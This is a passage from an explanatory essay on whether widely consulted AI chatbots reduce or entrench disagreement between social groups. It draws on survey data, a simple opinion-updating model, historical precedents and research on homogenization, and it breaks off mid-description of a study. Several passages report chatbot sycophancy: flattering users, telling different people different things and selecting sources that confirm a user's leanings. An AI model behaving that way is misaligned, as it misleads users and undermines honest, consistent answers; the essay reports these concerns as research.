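# Whether Widely Consulted AI Systems Reduce or Entrench Disagreement Between Social Groups

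## How an AI system could narrow or widen disagreement, and how that is measured

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT has the most users; its rivals include Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. People ask these programs for recipes and help with job applications, but also about vaccines, immigration, wars and candidates for office. Social groups, such as parties, religious communities, generations or nations, often hold opposed views on these subjects. Most of the research so far compares Democrats with Republicans in the United States, and its results may not apply to other groups or countries.

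A liberal and a conservative who read different newspapers may well put the same question to the same chatbot. If both get the same answer and take it seriously, their views could move closer. But the chatbot might answer them differently, only one of them might believe it, or they might quarrel about the chatbot as well.

### How many people ask

OpenAI reported more than a billion active users in July 2026 (AFP, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). By early November, OpenAI's Adam Fry put the figure at 1.2 billion and told an interviewer that ChatGPT receives about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google (Schwartz, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, 2026). OpenAI has not explained how it made that comparison.

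The most detailed figures come from the United States, where the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of American adults use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily. About four in ten search for information with them, and 13% get news from them. Use is concentrated, with 44% of adults using ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 8% Grok and 6% Claude, according to Pew's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). These shares can differ by party as well as by age, which would matter if supporters of each party came to use different chatbots. In Britain, the consumer organisation Which? found in September 2025 that 37% of people who searched with ChatGPT used no other AI search tool.

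News habits are changing more slowly than one would expect from the number of chatbot users. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 15% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, but 65% never did and only 1% preferred to get news that way. Far more people see AI answers without looking for them, so for many Americans the widely shared AI adviser is the summary at the top of a Google results page. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of adults saw AI summaries in search results at least sometimes that same month, and 59% saw them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025.

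The best comparison from outside the United States is a survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, mainly through growth in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette (2026) noted that weekly use reached 14% in South Korea and 12% in Greece but did not rise in Britain or the United States. Pew did find an increase in the United States, but it asked about use "at least sometimes", which is a looser test than use in a given week.

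Estimates for elections vary much more, and a good deal of the variation comes from how the questions are worded. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,273 American adults in mid-October 2026, in which 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. In May, 15% of 1,892 registered voters had said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 56% of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so as many as 44% do at least occasionally. That 44% covers politics in general, not just the midterms, and may include people who rarely use chatbots this way. The 8% is the best guide to deliberate election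 research, because Pew asked people what they were doing in the last weeks before the vote.

*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news report on the survey, lists how that 8% used chatbots: 76% looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all U.S. adults, asked for suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for.

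British figures are somewhat higher. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that as many as 13% of eligible voters may have used conversational AI to inform their choice in the 2024 general election. Before the local and devolved elections of May 2026, the think tank Demos put the share at 20% of adults, or more than 10 million people (Local Government Lawyer, 2026), but it counted AI search services as well as chatbots. In *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, Luxton, Frelin and colleagues (2026) found that 71% of respondents in Scotland that same month had never used a chatbot for election purposes, while 7% had used one to help them decide how to vote.

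Early users are unrepresentative of the public. Across the markets the Reuters Institute surveys, 16% of people on the far left and 15% of those on the far right use chatbots for news, compared with 10% on average. The institute attributes this to their greater interest in news. In Caucus AI's poll, only 9% of undecided voters expected to consult a chatbot about candidates. If these patterns hold, chatbots are first reaching people with firm views, who may be the hardest to persuade.

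### What shapes an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The model can easily give a good account of a view that many people have argued at length in print, but it tends to give a thin or distorted account of a view that few people have written about. With only this training, the model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, so it makes a poor adviser.

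Post-training, the later stage of training, turns the model into something people can consult. Human graders, or other models working from written guidelines, score sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of how a chatbot handles politics comes from this stage, including whether it takes a position on abortion, how many caveats it adds, and when it declines to answer. Post-training can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user, because graders often like being told they are right.

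The company then adds its own instructions, which the model receives before every conversation and users usually do not see. The company can change them without retraining the model, so a chatbot's behavior can change overnight. Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), recalled that ChatGPT had once flatly refused to answer a political question. When he tried again before the midterms, it said it would not tell him how to vote but offered to compare candidates against criteria he chose. New instructions, a new model or the wording of his question could explain the difference, and a user cannot tell which.

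For recent events, the system usually searches the web, adds passages from the pages it finds to the model's input, and composes an answer from them. The user's wording influences what it searches for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options in a mayoral race. Claude linked to voter guides and recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass. A conservative who asked for conservative guides would presumably have received different links and perhaps a different recommendation.

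Memory affects answers in a similar way. Many chatbots store notes from past conversations and feed them back to the model before it replies. Adapting answers to what a system has stored or inferred about a user is called personalization, and it means two people can type the same words and get different replies. Auditors have begun to measure how much answers vary with the user.

Training text, post-training and company instructions are largely the same for everyone who uses a given version of a chatbot, which makes its answers more alike. Differences in wording, search results and memory can make them differ. A common answer can still favour one side. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that outsiders struggle to know what biases are at work because companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose sources. He also worried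 that a chatbot may select material that supports the user's existing leanings, leaving the user more confident without having learned much. OpenAI says it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT politically neutral.

### What counts as disagreement

Suppose two groups rate their support for a carbon tax from 0 to 10. The first averages 3 and the second 7, so the *group gap*, the difference between two groups' average positions on the same question, is 4. *Convergence* means this gap narrows.

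*Dispersion* is how widely individual opinions spread, and researchers usually measure it with the standard deviation, roughly a typical person's distance from the overall average. Dispersion can change while the gap between group averages stays the same. If two people in one group are at 3 and two people in another are at 7, the standard deviation is 2. If the first pair moves to 1 and 5 and the second to 5 and 9, the group averages are still 3 and 7, but the standard deviation rises to about 2.8, entirely because people now disagree more within each group.

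*Affective polarization* is dislike and distrust of the opposing group, as distinct from disagreement about issues. Two parties could come to agree on carbon taxes and still dislike each other. Surveys often measure affective polarization by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100.

Readers of experiments have the most trouble distinguishing a change in opinions from a change in the gap between groups. If members of both groups talk with a chatbot that argues for the tax, and each group's average rises by half a point, to 3.5 and 7.5, the chatbot has persuaded people but the gap is still 4 points. This is *parallel updating*: both groups move the same way by similar amounts. Researchers cannot tell it from convergence using the average effect across all participants, which persuasion studies normally report first. They have to estimate the effect in each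 group separately and subtract one from the other, which requires a larger sample. With two groups of equal size and similar variability, the difference between their effects has twice the standard error of the overall average effect, so detecting a half-point change in the gap takes about four times as many participants as detecting a half-point change in opinion. A study that finds persuasion and "no significant difference between parties" may have been too small to detect a difference.

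### A worked example

A standard way to think about advice treats a person's new opinion as a weighted average of the old opinion and the advice:

new position = (1 − *w*)*x* + *wa*

Here *x* is the person's old position, *a* is the position the answer supports, and *w* is how much the person trusts the answer, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it outright). If both groups hear an answer that supports position 5 and *w* is 0.2, the first group moves from 3 to 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 and the second from 7 to 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6.

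| What the groups hear, and how far they trust it | First group (was 3) | Second group (was 7) | Gap (was 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hear 5; *w* = 0.2 for both | 3.4 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| Both hear 10; *w* = 0.2 for both | 4.4 | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| Both hear 2; *w* = 0.4 for the first group, 0 for the second | 2.6 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| First hears 2, second hears 8; *w* = 0.2 for both | 2.8 | 7.2 | 4.4 |

In the second row, an extreme answer narrows the gap exactly as much as a moderate one, provided both groups hear it and trust it equally, because the gap shrinks to (1 − *w*) times its old size whatever the answer is. Convergence is therefore not evidence that an answer was fair or true. In practice, the chatbot would probably lose one side's trust if it gave a lopsided answer, which leads to the third row.

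Researchers therefore first need to establish whether the groups get the same answer. If both groups trust the system equally, tailored answers widen the gap only if they are further apart than the groups' own views. Answers of 2 and 8 would widen it. Answers of 4 and 6 would still narrow it to 3.6, but a common answer would narrow it more.

Groups may not trust an AI system equally. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. In Caucus AI's poll, 37% of voters of color said AI information about candidates was at least as accurate as the candidates' own, compared with 28% of all respondents. On a related question, Gottfried and colleagues report that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lack confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas the parties hardly differed two years earlier. Unequal trust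 can narrow or widen a disagreement, depending on where the AI's answer lies. Suppose two groups hold positions of 3 and 7, and only the first trusts an answer of 5. If it moves 40% of the way toward that answer (*w* = 0.4), it reaches 3.8 and the gap falls from 4 to 3.2. An answer below 3 would widen the gap by moving the first group away from the second.

Two groups can read the same answer differently, and in the formula, *a* is the answer as the reader understands it. After reading a careful summary of the case for and against a carbon tax, each group may remember the half it liked. If one group takes the text as a 2 and the other as an 8, the result is the last row of the table, even though a comparison of the two transcripts would show no difference.

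Under the weighted-average formula, if two groups receive the same answer and trust it equally, the group that starts further from the answer always moves more. Parallel updating, such as both groups rising by half a point, therefore means that the groups gave the answer different weight, that they took different things from it, or that people respond to arguments in a way the formula does not capture.

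The model is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. It assumes that everyone consults the chatbot. If only 15% of each group did, the common answer in the first row would reduce the gap between the whole groups from 4 to 3.88. The model also puts no limit on the effect of repetition, so ten identical consultations would reduce a gap of 4 to 0.43, which is unrealistic for real people. It leaves out identity. Some people hold a position because their group holds it, and no answer on carbon taxes can make up for what they would lose by giving it up. The model also leaves out discussion with other people. Someone who has moved from 3 to 3.4 after consulting a chatbot goes back to friends who are still at 3, and may persuade them or be persuaded back.

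## The argument that chatbots bring views together, and what agreement can cost

Early in 2026 several writers argued that chatbots would reverse some of the fragmentation they blamed on social media. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews sorts communication technologies by whether they give a population more or fewer versions of reality. He calls social media "diverging" because each user gets a different selection of posts, and chatbots "converging" because they behave much the same for everyone until a user gives them context. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, people on X asked Grok whether she had tried to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, which displeased many conservatives in the thread. Matthews reports that the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave similar answers.

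In an essay that March, "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", the philosopher Dan Williams argued that social media "democratised" information by letting ordinary people bypass editors and experts, while chatbots "technocratise" it by returning influence to expert opinion. A summary on the Ukrainian news site Hvylya quotes him as saying that chatbots can persuade better than human experts because they answer each person's doubts without getting tired or frustrated, and do not make the listener feel looked down on.

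The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* calls AI a centralizing technology because a handful of companies now produce answers that people used to piece together from many websites. It cites a Pew study from March 2025 in which people who saw an AI summary in their search results were half as likely to click on a link. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, restated the case in November but limited it to people who turn to chatbots *instead of* scrolling a feed. The click figures show AI answers replacing visits to websites, but they don't measure time spent on feeds, and someone can stop clicking on search results while spending as long as ever on TikTok.

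All these writers are thinking mainly of facts, such as what a video shows or whether two drugs interact. If they are right, people's factual beliefs should become more similar, but the gap between parties would shrink only where the parties disagree because they believe different facts.

### Four premises

The argument that chatbots bring views together depends on only a few companies supplying them. These companies train their models on overlapping text, steer them toward expert opinion in post-training, and have commercial reasons to make them accurate.

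There are few suppliers. Like ChatGPT, Gemini now has more than a billion users a month, Kotran reports, and The Argument notes that only the largest companies and states can afford the hardware for a leading model. Its footnotes add two complications. Older models now run on a single workstation, so a group that dislikes the big companies' answers could run its own. People can also use the same chatbot for opposite purposes, since it will write the strongest case for almost any position. The Argument replies that the printing press also produced contradictory texts while a few institutions acted as gatekeepers. That comparison may hold for who controls the technology, but it does not support the prediction that views will converge, because two activists who ask the same chatbot to argue opposite sides may well come away further apart.

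Overlapping training text should make rival models answer alike, and they often do. Kelsey Piper, a writer at The Argument, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek the same 15 questions. She found liberal, secular values in all three, even in languages whose typical speakers do not share them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the probabilities that three since-replaced models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) gave for 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error on each question was its probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a forecasting crowd.

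The 0.77 correlation between the models' errors probably overstates how much the models have in common. Both models' errors on a question are measured against the same outcome, so two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no sources. Similarly, Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two models that get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will agree more often than chance predicts, even if they are unrelated.

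Researchers also disagree about how much chatbots' answers converge on questions that have no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared different companies' models on 100 open-ended prompts and found strikingly similar replies, sometimes with whole phrases in common. The study counted two replies as convergent if their similarity score was above 0.8. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also passed that mark. Pairs of the models' own replies passed it two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. The 2026 paper also found that changing the prompt reliably made replies more varied, but it did not settle whether the hivemind is real.

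The Argument says that developers use post-training to coach models to follow mainstream expert consensus, and that when models make mistakes, they err toward the mainstream. Mainstream and expert opinion mostly agree on whether a vaccine works, but experts have no consensus on what a country owes to migrants. On questions like the second, a model is likely to fall back on the views most common in its training text and among the people who graded its answers. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reviews research that gave GPT-3.5 standard questionnaires about values and morals a thousand times. The model's answers varied much less than people's and were closest to those of rich, educated Western societies. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but Piper found a similar leaning in newer ones, and The Argument reports that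 even xAI had little success when it tried to make Grok more conservative.

The economist Lionel Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, expects AI to weaken experts' authority. The essay opens with Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for COVID-19 and answered criticism by citing his credentials. A layperson could ask a chatbot what the trials had found. Page and Williams may both be right, since a chatbot can spread what most experts believe while making it harder for any one expert to demand trust.

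AI companies have commercial reasons to make chatbots accurate, but also to make them agreeable. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes Williams's argument that companies hoping to profit from "expert-level intelligence" have good reason to avoid partisan or false answers, which also expose them to lawsuits and bad publicity. Kotran adds that the most important customers are businesses, including law firms and investment banks, that need accurate answers. But a law firm, though quick to notice an invented precedent, has little reason to notice a slanted answer about abortion. Individual users, meanwhile, may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. Sycophancy worries Matthews most, because a chatbot that flatters everyone tells different people different things. Matthews suspects that serious cases involve a minority of users after long conversations, and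 that the threat of damages is pushing companies to fix them, but admits to not knowing. Roper distrusts the owners more than the products, writing that the owners have no interest in challenging the powerful and that Google has begun rewriting news headlines without publishers' permission.

Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and, according to Hvylya, says it comes mostly from his own use of chatbots. He expects an effect only "at the margin", and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism more than any change in the media. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) is more sceptical, predicting that most people will go on consuming little political news and that AI is more likely to reinforce their habits than to transform them. There may also be less for chatbots to reverse than the thesis assumes. The blog From Arse to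 Elbow (2026) argues that social media amplified polarization without causing it, and that traditional outlets such as Fox News and the *New York Times* have fed it more consistently.

### Print and television as precedents

Matthews and The Argument both compare chatbots with the printing press, but they disagree about what the press did. Matthews considers it the classic diverging technology. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* that medieval scholars could rarely lay one text beside another, because copying by hand was so slow. Printing let them compare texts, and they found contradictions to argue about. It also let Protestants spread their ideas more widely than earlier heretics ever had, which fed the Reformation's disputes over scripture.

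The Argument accepts that books multiplied. Western Europe produced 2.7 million in the 1300s, 12.5 million printed books between 1454 and 1500, and 217 million in the following century. But it follows another historian, James Simpson, in emphasizing that print also made culture more uniform. A London standard displaced many other varieties of written English, and the authorities could monitor publishing more closely. Cheap printed records helped states standardize their laws and collect taxes. Some of the centralization had other causes, however. Henry VIII's political decision to close the monasteries that produced and stored manuscripts concentrated the book trade in London, Oxford and Cambridge.

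Matthews and The Argument both expect convergence, but Matthews bases this on how chatbots differ from the printing press, and The Argument on how they resemble it. The printing press is therefore weak evidence for the forecast, since opposite comparisons with it lead to the same conclusion. Still, the two histories are compatible, because language and administration became more uniform while religious doctrine split. Chatbots could similarly lead people to write alike and cite the same facts while their politics stay as far apart as before.

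American network television is a closer parallel, because a few companies addressed almost everyone. Matthews, citing Charles Ponce de Leon's history of television news, reports that 90% of the sets in use at dinner time in the mid-1960s were showing one of the three network newscasts, and that 75% still were in the mid-1970s. With only three competitors, none had much to gain by being different. All three relied on politicians, diplomats and other official sources, and gave viewers the impression that everyone important held views within a narrow range. Americans in 1961 shared a picture of their country, but it was one in which support for the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South, counted as bias. That year the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in their favor. A few years later Smith could say the same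 things without trouble.

Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times*, who describes radio and television as media that gave elites a monopoly. A reader, J. W. Brewer, objected that American radio was cheap enough to serve minority tastes, whereas British law reserved radio for the BBC until the 1970s. Radio had different effects in the two countries, which suggests that regulation and cost will matter for chatbots too.

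Television viewers also knew that millions of others had seen the same broadcast on the same evening. A chatbot user gets an answer in private and cannot tell what anyone else was told.

### When everyone copies one adviser

People who rely on a single source all make its mistakes at the same time. The jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, shows why that matters. Suppose a group answers a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and each member is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A group of three will be right about 65% of the time, a group of eleven about 75%, and a group of 101 about 98%. Larger groups do better because their members' separate mistakes cancel out.

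If all 101 people instead copy one adviser that is right 80% of the time, each person improves from 60% to 80%, but the group falls from 98% to 80%, and nobody dissents when the adviser is wrong. Even if only 20 people copy the adviser and the other 81 judge for themselves, the majority is right about 87% of the time, so the group still loses most of its advantage over the adviser. If 30 copy it, the majority is right about 81% of the time, because a bloc that large nearly always decides the vote.

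The 98% figure depends on three strong assumptions. The question must have a right answer, which excludes most disputes about values. People must also be right more often than not. If each were right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 would be right only about 2% of the time. Most importantly, people must make their mistakes independently, which they have never done. Even before chatbots existed, they shared newspapers, teachers and friends, and copied one another.

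A standard formula shows roughly how much this reply matters. If the errors of *N* people have an average correlation of ρ, their average estimate is about as reliable as that of *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent people. With ρ at 0.2, the middle of Spiro's range for human forecasters, 101 people are about as reliable as five independent people. Five independent people who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 68% of the time. The formula is for averages, not votes, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a realistic crowd could do better by copying the 80% adviser. But if everyone copies, nobody will be left who reached a different answer for a good reason and can point out the adviser's mistake.

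The adviser also has to be more accurate than the crowd, and in Spiro's data it was not. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score (the average squared error of a forecast, so lower is better) of 0.084, against 0.161 for the best of the three models. But those forecasters are unusually skilled, and today's models are much stronger than the ones in the study.

Asking several chatbots may not restore much independence. By the same formula, Spiro's three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, though the shared outcomes inflate the correlation used to calculate that figure. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model, betting against each other in a simulated market, were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was no more accurate than a single copy alone.

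Spiro also looked for signs that people had picked up the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts shifted in the models' direction, but no further than their general movement toward the truth would explain. We can infer little about the present from this, because the later forecasts date from soon after February 1, 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long, and the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The study also suggests that the models' errors may not have been new. Before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters already tended to err in the same subject areas as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across just five areas. This is what one would expect if the models had learned their biases from people.

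### Narrower writing and reasoning

Sourati and colleagues argue that language models make the people who use them more alike in language, perspective and reasoning.

The evidence is strongest for writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes one study in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to each other, and another in which argumentative essays became less diverse across people who wrote with a model. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes a growing body of work showing that AI can improve a single piece while making the whole collection less varied.

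People can write alike and still hold different opinions. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* describes an analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that models made style more uniform but left the core content alone. But style also carries information about the writer. Sourati and colleagues report that it is harder to predict an author's political affiliation, personality or age after a model has polished the text. They regard this mainly as a loss, though they accept that a standard language can reduce prejudice against people who write in a dialect. A standard language might also calm some political arguments, if readers react to signs of which side a writer is on.

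Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that content can change too. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Heavy use of the chatbot was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. But participants with access decided how much to use it, and only about half relied on it heavily. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the chatbot write. A neutral essay also does not show that the writer's own opinion changed.

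A second test in the same paper avoids the problem of self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise them using the comments that human experts had given the students. The students' own revisions had been small and varied in direction, while all three companies' models made larger changes in the same direction. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, the models could alter the argument. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, and the grammar edit changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

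There is less evidence about reasoning. Sourati and colleagues use "reasoning diversity" to mean differences such as the one between Menominee children, who often group animals by shared habitat, and European-American children, who tend to group them by biological category. Their evidence that AI affects how people think comes largely from brainstorming experiments, in which participants using ChatGPT produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, but different participants' ideas were more alike. Levine (2026), in *semantic collapse in LLMs and in human affairs*, describes a new study by Kong, Lai, Piao and Evans in which conversations among five models covered fewer and fewer ideas as they went on. That study did not include people. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of most earlier research, which compared text written entirely by AI with text written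 entirely by humans and so could not show what happens when people use AI as a helper.

Sourati and colleagues fear that the narrowing will reinforce itself as people publish text that models helped write and companies train new models on that text. They also say nobody has yet followed users long enough to know whether the narrowing changes how they think.

### Agreement on whose terms

Some critics would object even if chatbots did bring people together. Sourati and colleagues argue that models reproduce the norms of wealthy, highly educated, English-speaking people rather than drawing users toward a neutral center, and that this creates an "illusion of consensus" that hides other views. Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, treats chatbots as depolarizing because they nudged people away from the extremes in his simulation. But whether a position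 is extreme depends on what other people think at the time, as when Howard K. Smith's views were too extreme by CBS's standards in 1961.

A model may be especially poor at recognizing a minority view that will later prevail. John Wihbey points out that models learn from the human past, while democratic life often depends on people voicing knowledge they had not put into words before. Residents who suspect that a factory is making them ill may know something no expert has published, and a model that defers to published opinion will tend to reassure them.

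Williams recognizes part of this problem. He compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, in which specialists would assemble the facts and explain them to the public. According to Hvylya, he concedes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that chatbots could reduce the diversity of views in society. Lippmann's bureaus would have been set up to inform the public, whereas private companies run the chatbots. The Argument welcomes chatbots' centralizing effect but warns that a shared picture of reality need not be true and that it is unclear who will control it. As an example of such control, Sourati and colleagues cite the Chinese model Qwen, which refuses to answer some politically sensitive questions.

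This objection is weaker in disputes about facts than in disputes where groups want different things. Whether Renee Good drove at the agent does not depend on where the political center lies, and people lose nothing by coming to agree on the correct answer. In a dispute over a carbon tax, a chatbot that tells both sides how much the tax would add to fuel prices gives them the same fact to argue from. If it tells them that the tax is reasonable, it takes a side, though the gap between them might narrow just as much.

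## How groups come to fight over authorities they share

Historians and sociologists have described sources that people divided over even though almost everyone respected them. These cases bear on the hope that chatbots will bring people together, which assumes that people who consult and believe the same source end up closer. A *contested authority* is a source that opposed groups all consult or invoke while disputing its meaning, its fairness or who controls it. Such disputes can produce *interpretive factions*, groups that each define themselves by their own reading of a source their rivals also use. Scripture, science and constitutional courts have all become contested authorities, though in different ways, while weather forecasts mostly have not.

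### Luther and Zwingli at Marburg

Early Protestants rejected the pope's authority and agreed that the Bible was the final authority on doctrine. By the late 1520s they were quarrelling over Jesus's words at the Last Supper, "This is my body." Martin Luther held that Christ's body was physically present in the bread of communion. Ulrich Zwingli, the leading reformer in Zurich, thought the sentence was figurative and the bread stood for the body.

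Philip of Hesse, a Protestant prince, wanted a military alliance and needed the theologians to make peace first, according to the introduction to Osiander's eyewitness report. He invited Luther and Zwingli to his castle at Marburg in October 1529. Nobody kept an official transcript, according to *The Marburg Colloquy of 1529* (1945), so historians rely on notes that observers wrote up afterwards. In an account in the Christian Classics Ethereal Library, Luther chalked the words "This is my body" on the table and rejected any metaphorical interpretation. Zwingli's ally Johannes Oecolampadius replied that the Bible is full of metaphors. Luther did not deny it, but he wanted a reason to assume one in a sentence that was clear without it.

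The two sides disagreed about who has to prove that a sentence in the Bible is a metaphor, so quoting more verses could not settle the dispute. They could not look up the rule for deciding this in the Bible either, because they would have needed it to interpret whatever passage they found.

They agreed on nearly everything else. German History in Documents and Images' *The Marburg Colloquy* reproduces the articles that ten theologians signed on October 3. They endorsed fourteen without reservation, on subjects from the Trinity to infant baptism, and most of the fifteenth, on communion. They left open only whether Christ's body and blood were "corporally present" in the bread and wine, and promised to treat each other with Christian love as far as conscience allowed. Neither side felt bound by the document. Its modern editors think the strategy probably widened the quarrel and made it easier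 for each side to call the other heretical. The quarrel eventually led to two separate Protestant confessions, the Lutheran and the Reformed. A survey of the signatories' beliefs would have found little difference between the groups, yet the one question they left open came to distinguish them.

How much the question mattered to people depended partly on their role. According to the introduction to Zwingli's report in *The Marburg Colloquy*, Strasbourg's preachers tended to support Zwingli, while its leading magistrates wanted Protestant unity and backed Philip.

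The literary scholar Stanley Fish gave a general account of such disagreements in *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980). Fish once left a list of linguists' names on a blackboard and told his next class, who were studying religious verse, that it was a poem. The students interpreted it in detail, connecting the name "Jacobs" with Jacob's ladder. Fish concluded that readers bring to a text ways of reading they have learned from a group, which he called an interpretive community. In terms of the weighted-average formula in the first section, Luther and Zwingli both trusted the text completely (*w* = 1) but got different values of *a* from it.

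Fish's theory fits Marburg less well than it first seems to. The same men, with the same habits of reading, agreed on fourteen articles and disagreed on the fifteenth. Fish could reply that they belonged to one interpretive community for the fourteen and to two for the fifteenth, but then the theory only labels a disagreement after it has happened. It also does not explain why this disagreement led to separate churches when many others did not.

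### Who may speak for science

Science has no single text to argue about, so disputes are more often about who speaks for it. Gauchat (2012), in *Politicization of Science in the Public Sphere*, analyzed answers from 30,802 respondents to the General Social Survey between 1974 and 2010. The survey asks Americans whether they have "a great deal," "only some" or "hardly any" confidence in the people running the scientific community. Over the period, conservatives went from the most trusting group to the least. The share of them with a great deal of trust fell from 48% to 35%, according to WGBH's *Study Conservatives Trust in Science at Record Low* (2012). Liberals and moderates showed no significant change, although moderates had trusted science least for most of the period.

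Trust fell faster among conservatives with college degrees than among those who had only finished high school, so lack of education does not explain the decline. Gauchat suggests that educated people are better at recognizing which findings conflict with their politics. Conservatives had not lost faith in institutions generally either, because their trust in the federal government rose while George W. Bush was president. Gauchat's preferred explanation combines a conservative movement that built its own sources of knowledge with the growth of "regulatory science", the research that bodies such as the Environmental Protection Agency use to justify rules. In additional analyses, conservatives were most negative about government funding of science and the use of science in policy. Gauchat accepts that the data cannot establish the cause.

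The Cultural Cognition Project, Yale law professor Dan Kahan's research group, objects that Gauchat's result depends on one response level in one part of one survey item, which cannot measure trust in science. The objection has some force, because only 6.6% of respondents over the whole period chose "hardly any", so Gauchat was probably measuring a loss of enthusiasm more than the spread of outright distrust. He also found that conservatives answered a range of other questions about science less favourably, but most of those were asked only from 2006 onward, too late to show a trend.

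More recent figures show a wide gap between the parties. In Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans have at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's best interests. The survey covered 5,111 adults in October 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review. Most of the decline in Republican confidence came between April 2020 and December 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it fell 22 points. Gauchat, using a different question, had found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans over 1974–2010, and a gradual decline among conservatives. The relationship between education and confidence still differs by party. Among Democrats, 56% of college graduates have a great deal of confidence in scientists, compared with 37% of those without a degree, while Republicans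 show no similar gap.

About two-thirds of Republicans express confidence in scientists. Much of the argument between the parties is about how far scientists' authority should extend. Democrats are far more likely than Republicans to want scientists to take an active part in making policy, according to Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024).

People who respect science can also disagree about which scientists count as experts. Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested this in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), with about 1,500 American adults. Participants read about a fictional author who had a doctorate from one elite university, held a post at another and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers randomly assigned them an excerpt from the author's book that described a risk as high or low. The excerpts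 covered global warming, nuclear waste and laws that let people carry concealed handguns. Participants then rated whether the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

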